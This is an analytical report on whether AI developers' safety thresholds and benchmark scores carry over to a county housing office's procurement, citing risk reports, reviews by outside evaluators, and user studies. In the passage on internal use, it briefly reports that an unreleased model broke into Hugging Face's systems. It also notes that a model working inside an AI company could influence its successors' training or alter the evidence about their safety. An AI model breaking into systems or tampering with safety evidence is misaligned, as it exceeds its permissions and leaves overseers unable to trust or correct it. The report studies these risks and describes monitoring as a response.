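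Claude Opus 5.5 is the most ordinary of the four cases. Anthropic treated it as having reached CB-1, so the planned protections for that level apply: classifiers, access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers, bounties for finding ways around the classifiers, and security measures against theft. Anthropic's policy calls for protections at CB-2 that cover more kinds of use. The difference between the levels may matter less in practice than it seems, since gentic.news reports that Anthropic gave the earlier Mythos 5 protections for both levels despite judging that it had not reached CB-2.

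None of this evidence concerns a particular customer. CB-1 is about people with basic technical training anywhere, and Anthropic's conclusion is the same for a hospital pharmacy and a shop's chat window. The classifiers can also fail without any change to the model. According to the 2026 blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months and raised its rating of the risk from known weapons as a result. Anyone who cited Anthropic's published safeguards during those months as a reason to rely on a model was citing protection that was partly missing.

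Developers also reuse their own findings between releases. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, had no worrying new tendencies and therefore posed the same very low alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions). In August, Anthropic raised its general rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". A rating based on an earlier one can be out of date if the earlier one has changed, so a customer should check the dates of both.

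### Use inside the company

A developer's staff usually use a model before its public release, and the frameworks treat this internal use differently. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover every public model, but they have to cover an internal one only if Anthropic decides that it could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well above those of models already covered. Models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always meet this condition. A greater ability to help with weapons would not be enough to require coverage, presumably because the company is more worried about outsiders making weapons than about its own staff doing so.

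The timing differs too. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a risk analysis with it. For an internal model, it has 30 days from when it decides that the model poses significantly greater risks, and staff may already be using the model by then.

Some risks are greater when a developer uses a model internally. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own. A model that works inside an AI company could influence how its successors learn or alter the evidence about their safety, while one that reads a county's rent applications can't. The developer's finding on these risks transfers well to the county because the developer's setting is the riskier one.

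OpenAI has separate safety reviews for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It strengthened these controls after an unreleased model broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face in July. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety standards. The Critical threshold applies at every stage, since OpenAI requires safeguards during development, but the safeguards vary with what the model can access.

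Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its higher capability levels for AI research. Like Anthropic, it singles out AI research in its framework because that is where a model can do the most damage inside an AI company.

A salesperson may tell the county that the developer itself uses the model every day. That is some evidence that the model is useful. But if the developer monitors its own staff's sessions and the county has no monitoring, the developer had its good experience with a safeguard that the county lacks.

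### A threshold met by a trend

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research produced the hardest case of 2026. The company meets it if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling.

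METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The best estimate of the speedup is almost exactly at the threshold. From the same interval, a company that waits for proof could conclude that the threshold isn't met, and a cautious company could conclude that it can't rule the threshold out.

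METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which they regard as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the acceleration threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

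On 9 November, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The next day, it told investors in an amended prospectus that it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true because the determination was about expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress, while the card was about one model.

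The policy allows this because its definition covers acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects. But it creates a problem for anyone who cites the result, because the sentence "the model is below the developer's threshold for automated research" was true of Mythos 5.2 on the day the company declared the threshold met. The policy also requires outside review of heavily redacted reports, but that requirement refers to a model that crosses the threshold, so a finding based on a trend might not trigger it.

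### Outside reviews and the developers' replies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, is the broadest assessment of the frameworks. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, which means much of the shortfall is not due to missing knowledge.

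The finding most relevant to thresholds is that every company scored below 25 per cent on risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. If a company hasn't decided how much risk it accepts, it can't show that a test score of 35 per cent, or any other score, keeps the risk low enough.

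The scores also have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they acknowledge that the grading was partly subjective. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI is rewriting its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity requires a model to automate parts of an attack, even though a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything. According to the critique, it is also very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

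Anthropic gives a reason for this vagueness in its policy, though not in reply to these critics. The company says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. It would therefore like outside bodies to judge the arguments. This is a reasonable description of the science, but it removes the fixed standard that a threshold was supposed to provide. A customer told that a model is "below the threshold" is relying on an argument and needs to know who checked it.

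Existing checks have found weaknesses. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise its text, and METR (2026) updated its review in anticipation of the changes.

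MCNAIR, another outside reviewer, examined how Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and noted how much the decision depended on tests that need a lot of expert labour. The newest automated CB-2 test that it knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Tests with experts may well be better evidence, but they are slow and expensive, and few outsiders could repeat them.

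Anthropic's fullest reply to a reviewer came after METR's November report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up in its AI development would show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious argument, but the redactions also prevent readers from seeing some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk.

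Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include such evaluators, along with risk assessments and audits. These evaluators could check whether a developer applied its thresholds properly to a model. They would look for risks involving weapons, sabotage and runaway research, so the county would still have to find out from its supplier which version it is buying and which safeguards come with it.

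## How well benchmark scores predict results in use

The third ground in the county memo is the model's 91 per cent on a test of general knowledge. The manager might turn that into a rule that any model bought in future must score at least 85 per cent. Such a rule assumes that a model that scores well will also work well in the office. Researchers have checked similar assumptions in medicine, laboratory biology and software by comparing models' scores with what people achieved using the models, or with experts' assessments of the models' work. In all three fields the scores overstated how well the models did in use, but for different reasons, and a stricter cutoff would address only some of them.

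### Members of the public with medical chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined that they had the symptoms, chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that would count as relevant.

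Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3 per cent of cases. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group.

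The transcripts show where the models' advantage disappeared.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out information that the doctors' text contained. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described the bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

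Some participants also missed relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7 per cent were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

If a health service had required a score of at least 85 per cent, all three models would have passed on naming conditions but failed on choosing the right response, where the best scored 64.7 per cent. A patient would probably care more about the second score, because the choice of response determines whether anyone calls an ambulance. A cutoff is therefore incomplete unless its author specifies which of the model's answers it applies to.

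Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60 per cent, but their scores were largely unrelated to the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

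Suppliers sometimes test a system with simulated users, which costs far less than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues also tried this, using GPT-4o to play the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than the real participants. When simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing a response in one scenario than in another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated. A supplier's results with simulated clerks would deserve the same doubt until someone compared them with results from real clerks.

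The experiment is limited in that its participants were not actually ill, its scenarios covered common conditions, and its data date from August to October 2024. Newer models do better on medical benchmarks, and one that asked patients more questions might recover some of the missing information. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores will lead to better results for users, and they recommend tests with real people before any public release.

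The county's system would avoid part of the problem if it read the application file directly, because no clerk would have to describe the case to the model. A clerk would still have to tell a correct flag from a mistaken one, which is the kind of choice the participants made badly.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Models already outperform experts on some of the tests of biological knowledge that developers use for their weapons thresholds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners with practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google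 DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve and trained them in safety, but gave no instructions for the procedures. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

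The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which was 5.2 per cent with AI (4 of 77) and 6.6 per cent without it (5 of 76). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is only weak evidence that the models were useless, but it counts against the expectation of experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27 per cent of the beginners in the AI group would complete the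 whole process.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 per cent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the true value has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 per cent. This is the more informative estimate, but it deserves less weight than one from an analysis planned before the trial.

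The models' knowledge did carry over to one task, growing human cells in a dish. With AI, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for this task, but they struggled to assemble pieces of DNA because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials.

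Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so some of the skill is probably easier to learn by watching.

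The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and people's skill with them are changing. A developer could not cite this trial as evidence that a model from late 2026 gives beginners little help.

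The effect of this gap depends on how somebody uses the score. A developer that adds safeguards once a model passes a biology test will err on the side of caution if the test overstates how much the model helps people. If the test has the same flaw, a buyer who requires a score of at least 85 per cent as proof of usefulness will buy systems that help less than expected. An office that uses a developer's safety test to choose systems therefore can't rely on the overestimate to make its decisions more cautious.

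Readers of new benchmark results may still infer how much a model would help someone from how many questions it answers correctly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much help a novice could get from a model. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 per cent correctly, but that figure does not measure what a novice could do with the answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the centre, asked in November for comments on a draft about measuring such help, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

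### Code that passes the tests

Software offers a cleaner comparison because a model can finish a whole task without a human user. The popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to accept it.

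In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68 per cent of the human ones.

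METR used that 68 per cent to correct for inconsistency among reviewers. If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, the corrected score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50 per cent. After this correction, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem.

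Here, benchmark scores differ from results in use mainly because the tests check less than the job requires. A housing office could have the same problem with a model that reaches the right decision on an application but explains it in a letter a supervisor would not sign.

The manager can't correct for the gap by subtracting 24 points from every score, because it was 18 points in one project and 23 in another, and averaged 35 without METR's correction. The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025. Models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. However, the maintainers overlooked missing tests in the patches, which favoured the models.

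METR also found weak evidence that the models' test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than their acceptance rates, which would make a fixed cutoff less meaningful over time. The difference mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

### Flawed questions and remembered answers

A benchmark can also mislead because its questions are faulty. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove bad problems from an older set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, mostly tests that required a particular solution or checked for features the problem description did not mention.

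Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem but none of these would score about 84 per cent and fail a cutoff of 85 per cent.

A model can pass some of the faulty problems if it has seen the answers in training, which developers call contamination. The problems come from public projects whose code developers often use as training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks, together worth 6 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, the model's written reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. The audit doesn't establish how many points each model gained from contamination.

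Other estimates differ. Epoch AI earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, although its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a good patch. Models can write bad patches for problems that also have bad tests, so this result contradicts the audit less than it seems to. OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers checked whether the models' rejected solutions were correct.

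OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An audit with AI agents and a final check by a researcher classed 200 of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers classed 249 that way. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, had reported a separate audit of the whole set, which judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

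These faults can raise scores as well as lower them, because some tests were so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. A score of 80.3 per cent means the model passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right about the 249 broken ones, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

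OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people trust, but its first audit also reported contamination in its own model, and outsiders have criticised both benchmarks. A buyer should ask when the questions became public, whether the model's developer could have trained on them, and whether anyone has audited them. A score of 91 per cent on a well-known general-knowledge test may well reflect contamination, since people have had years to copy the questions and answers across the web.

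One remedy is to keep the questions secret, as Scale AI did by withholding DualChem's questions from developers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the standards agency started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data kept out of their training. Organisations can submit their own datasets and learn how leading models perform on them. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet offer much to a housing office. A housing office would also have to consider carefully whether to share tenants' files.

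### Questions from a different population

Even a sound, secret test covers only some kinds of question, and next year's rent applications may not resemble them. NIST published guidance in February 2026 that addresses part of this problem. It separates benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, the expected score on the wider population of similar questions. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that the two can differ and need separate calculations. NIST tested its recommended method on 22 models and three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

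The difference between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy matters when a manager applies a cutoff of 85 per cent. Suppose the model answered 91 of the 100 questions on the general-knowledge test correctly, for a benchmark accuracy of 91 per cent. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its generalised accuracy runs from about 84 to 95 per cent, so the manager couldn't be sure that it exceeds 85 per cent. With 1,000 questions and the same percentage correct, the interval would run from about 89 to 93 per cent, entirely above the cutoff.

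Adding questions to the benchmark can't fix the larger problem, because the formula only holds if future questions come from the same pool as the benchmark's. Rent applications come from a different pool, with handwriting, missing pages, several languages and applicants who have three part-time jobs. When outside researchers tested a widely used sepsis alert on another hospital's patients, it performed much worse than its maker had reported.

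### What carries over

Scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how well any one of them will work. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that the four models that led on SWE-bench Verified also led on its new, harder benchmark, but with considerably lower scores. A buyer could therefore have used the old benchmark to identify the leading group, but not to predict how those models would score on harder work. METR also accepts that benchmarks can help compare models, and treats them as one piece of evidence among several.

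This comparison was between two benchmarks, though, and rankings may change when people use the models. In the medical experiment, Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions when given the full scenario, and Command R+ was the worst. In conversation with participants, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest in their final answers. The differences between the models were small enough that chance could explain the reordering, but a buyer looking for the best model for patients would have learned little from the scores.

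Scores may also carry over better when the test closely resembles the work. In the laboratory trial, cell culture comes closest to an example, because much of the task was following written steps. Scores are more likely to predict how well a county's model finds a date on a typed form than how well it advises a worried tenant by chat. According to Executive Gov, a news site about US government contracting, NIST's draft guidance describes benchmarks as better suited to structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers than to tasks with a human in the loop.

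### Advice from researchers and standards bodies

Researchers who study testing use the word "valid" to describe a claim drawn from a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Cornell Tech, brings this idea from psychology to AI. An evaluator must first decide whether the claim concerns a criterion (a concrete result, such as correct decisions on rent applications) or a construct (an underlying ability, such as reasoning). The evaluator then states the claim and looks for evidence appropriate to it.

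The county's 91 per cent score is direct evidence that the model can answer this kind of knowledge question. It is also some evidence of general knowledge, provided that the model had not seen the questions. To apply the score to decisions on rent applications, the manager would also have to argue that general knowledge is what limits performance on them. That seems unlikely, since the work depends mostly on careful reading and the county's own rules.

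Official guidance mostly concerns how to run a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released as a draft in January 2026 according to Executive Gov, is mainly for technical staff, including those at organisations that deploy AI. NIST acknowledges in it that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which comes from an international network of AI measurement bodies, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. An office can therefore buy a test that follows the best available practice and still have no guidance on which uses the score justifies.

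A few projects try to close the gap between benchmark scores and results in use. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme assesses systems in varied real-world conditions and combines experts' judgements with feedback from human testers. Its pilot covers large language models.

Safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour, have weaknesses of their own. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, found that many are at an early stage and cover only a limited range of harms. Some use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren concludes that a single score cannot fully describe a model's risk, and recommends adding adversarial testing by human experts and monitoring after release. Researchers at the European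 Commission (2025) were similarly critical of benchmarks in general after reviewing about 110 studies of their shortcomings.

On a safety test, a cutoff has a different meaning because it limits how many unsafe answers a buyer will accept. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time on AILuminate, which tests whether models resist dangerous requests. A buyer who required a score of at least 85 per cent would accept unsafe answers to up to 15 in every 100 dangerous requests. That might be tolerable in a tool that only thirty clerks can use, but much less so in a public chatbot.

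To save money, Vanschoren suggests giving every model a cheap capability test and running expensive safety tests only on those that exceed a minimum score. But models intended for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis would get the expensive tests whatever their score. The study deals with systemic risk, but this exception also makes sense for models used by offices that decide about people's housing.

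### The effect of a stricter cutoff

If benchmark scores overstate results in use, whether it helps to raise the required score from, say, 85 to 95 per cent depends on why the scores and results differ.

| Cause of the gap | What a score of at least 85 per cent leaves open | Effect of requiring 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| People change the result | Whether staff supply the right information and recognise a good answer | Little; Llama 3 scored 99 per cent alone, and its users still did worse than the control group at naming conditions |
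| The test checks less than the job requires | Whether a supervisor would accept the work | Some, if models that score higher also improve on what the test omits |
| Questions are faulty | How high a model could score by answering correctly | Harmful if 95 per cent is above what a careful model can reach |
| The model saw the questions in training | How the model does on new questions | Possibly harmful, because it favours models that remember the answers |
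| The office's cases differ from the test questions | The error rate on the office's cases | Unknown until somebody tests those cases |

A minimum benchmark score is easier to defend as a reason to reject a model than as a reason to approve one. A general model that gets a third of simple reading questions wrong probably won't handle rent applications well enough, so the office can skip the trial. The rule should still allow exceptions, because a small model that a supplier has trained on benefit forms might score 60 per cent on general knowledge and read payslips better than any larger model.

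## Deciding whether local evidence must come first

A model that reaches the county manager's minimum score has still only passed someone else's test. The manager can either gather evidence in the housing office before relying on the score, or switch the system on and see what happens. The argument for gathering evidence first has four steps:

1. What justifies a general threshold is a link between the quantity it measures and some harm or benefit.
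2. That link depends on the setting.
3. The new setting may differ from the old one in ways that nobody has checked.
4. Whoever reuses the threshold should therefore first show that the link holds in the new setting.

The argument is sound for some uses and weak for others.

### Thresholds that also provide certainty

Some thresholds are also justified because they are uniform and easy to check. A town does not have to show that its own 18-year-olds vote wisely before it lets them vote. Lawmakers choose a single voting age partly because everyone can tell which side of it they are on. Similarly, a developer that sells one model across the United States can calculate once whether it used more than 10²⁶ operations. If each state had to establish the link between compute and harm for itself, the developer might face many different thresholds for the same model.

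This is a good reason not to demand local evidence for a trigger, but the certainty it provides is only about who has duties.

### Links that hold almost everywhere

Some links are stable enough that nobody needs to check them again. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, gives the example of parachutes, which prevent serious injury in very different people. The effect is so large that differences in bone strength hardly matter. An assessor can apply the same test to an AI system by comparing the size of the effect with the differences between the two settings.

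General evidence that a model fails at a task carries over to specific deployments more often than evidence that it succeeds. A model that can't read Spanish will fail in every office that receives letters in Spanish, but one that reads Spanish perfectly could still fail because of poor scans, unfamiliar rules or hurried clerks, since success depends on every stage working. A low score can therefore justify rejecting a model without a local trial.

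Success on one task is a much less reliable guide to success on another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six varied benchmarks for AI agents in which the correlation between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A correlation of 1 would mean that the systems ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. At 0.32, a buyer who picked the leader on one benchmark could easily choose a system that is mediocre on the other.

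A conclusion drawn by combining several sound studies can also be unsound. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) mentions companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, because the tools looked up answers in legal sources. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries.

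Suppose a salesperson tells the county that the model is wrong 9 per cent of the time, and that clerks in another office caught 95 per cent of their system's errors. Multiplying 9 per cent by the 5 per cent that clerks missed suggests that only 0.45 per cent of cases would end in a mistake. But the 9 per cent comes from general-knowledge questions, and the clerks were checking a different product on different forms. Even if both figures are correct, nobody has shown that the clerks would catch this model's errors. Reynolds recommends checking, wherever results from two studies are combined, whether the studies concern the same system, people, conditions, outcome and period.

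### Differences that nobody has checked

Two settings always differ in some way, so a critic could say that this argument would prevent anyone from learning from anyone else. Reiss describes the dilemma. If any difference can block a transfer, no result ever carries over. If only a compelling reason can block one, many bad transfers go ahead, because people usually have some reason for doubt but rarely a compelling one.

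A manager need only consider differences in the factors that produce the result. For a system that reads payslips, the quality of the scans matters and the size of the county's budget probably doesn't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state the users, tasks, organisation and version of the AI system to which its findings apply, and what further evidence would extend them. With that statement, a manager would know what to check.

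### Who has to show that the link holds

If nobody has evidence either way, someone has to bear the burden of proof. One view, which philosophers call simple induction, places it on doubters by assuming that a result carries over until someone gives a reason to think it doesn't. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that, oddly, ignorance then makes the transfer easier to justify, because people who know little about either setting can name few differences. For example, a manager who had never looked at the county's files would have the best case for skipping the test.

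*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) places the burden on the institution that relies on an output to make consequential decisions about people. The institution should state the claim it relies on, give the evidence, and explain where the evidence stops applying. If the evidence falls short, the institution can gather more, narrow its use of the system, or withdraw the claim and reconsider the decisions the claim affected. This seems right for the housing office, because the office chose how to use the system and the tenants can't inspect it.

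However, Reynolds notes that no single party sees every step from the benchmark to the consequences, so developers and deployers have to divide the work. The developer knows what it tested, and *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that evaluators should report the configuration they tested and which claims about deployment their evidence supports. The office can then compare that configuration with its own and supply the evidence about its clerks and applicants.

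A burden of proof also means little if nobody checks the evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Few were binding, and self-assessment was the most common arrangement.

Critics raise three practical objections to placing the burden on whoever reuses a threshold.

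A small organisation may be unable to afford a local test, though some tests cost less than they sound. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to compare the system's output with an old decision, 300 applications take 50 hours. Testing is harder for a clinic with no specialist to check the answers. The clinic could rely on evidence from a similar clinic, share the cost with others or ask the supplier to pay. If none of these is possible, it can use the system for something less consequential. The cost of a test doesn't reduce the harm an untested system might do, but it is a good reason not to require one where the possible harm is small.

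**Rare and catastrophic harms.** No county can find out from its own records whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and its manager would learn nothing from the absence of such attacks there. Requiring local evidence would therefore be pointless. The developer has to provide the evidence, and the county only has to check that it has the safeguards the developer relied on.

A small test can give an office false confidence. A system that gets one file in ten wrong has a 12 per cent chance of passing a test on 20 files without an error. Fifty files are too few to reliably distinguish 90 per cent accuracy from 85, but they would almost certainly reveal a fall from 90 to 60. The office should therefore use a small test to look for large problems, and should not treat a perfect result as proof that the system makes no errors.

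### The extrapolator's circle

A deeper objection is that local evidence seems to make the general threshold useless. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*. To trust that a result applies in a new setting, a person must know that the new setting resembles the old one in the respects that matter. But anyone who knows the new setting that well could apparently answer the question directly.

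Steel's main example, as Trott recounts it, is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. Scientists could not deliberately expose people to it, so they needed to know whether humans were more like rats or mice. If they had already known everything about how aflatoxin affects the human body, they would not have needed either animal.

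The county faces a similar problem. Suppose a nearby city has tested the system on its own rent applications with good results. The manager could find out whether those results carry over by running the system on the county's files, but the city's results would then seem unnecessary.

Steel proposes comparing the two settings only at the stages where they are likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that any earlier difference would affect. He calls this comparative process tracing. For example, researchers compared how mice, rats and humans break down aflatoxin, using human cells in a laboratory for some of the comparisons. They found that mice detoxify it very effectively at the second stage, while rats and humans do not. They concluded that the rat was the better guide, without having traced the whole process in people.

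The county could do the same with its scans. The model reads only the text that the recognition software extracts from each payslip, so the manager can compare that text with a sample of the original payslips. If the names, dates and amounts are correct, differences in paper, handwriting or scanner don't matter. The model applies the county's own income rules after this step, so the manager would have to check separately whether it applies them correctly.

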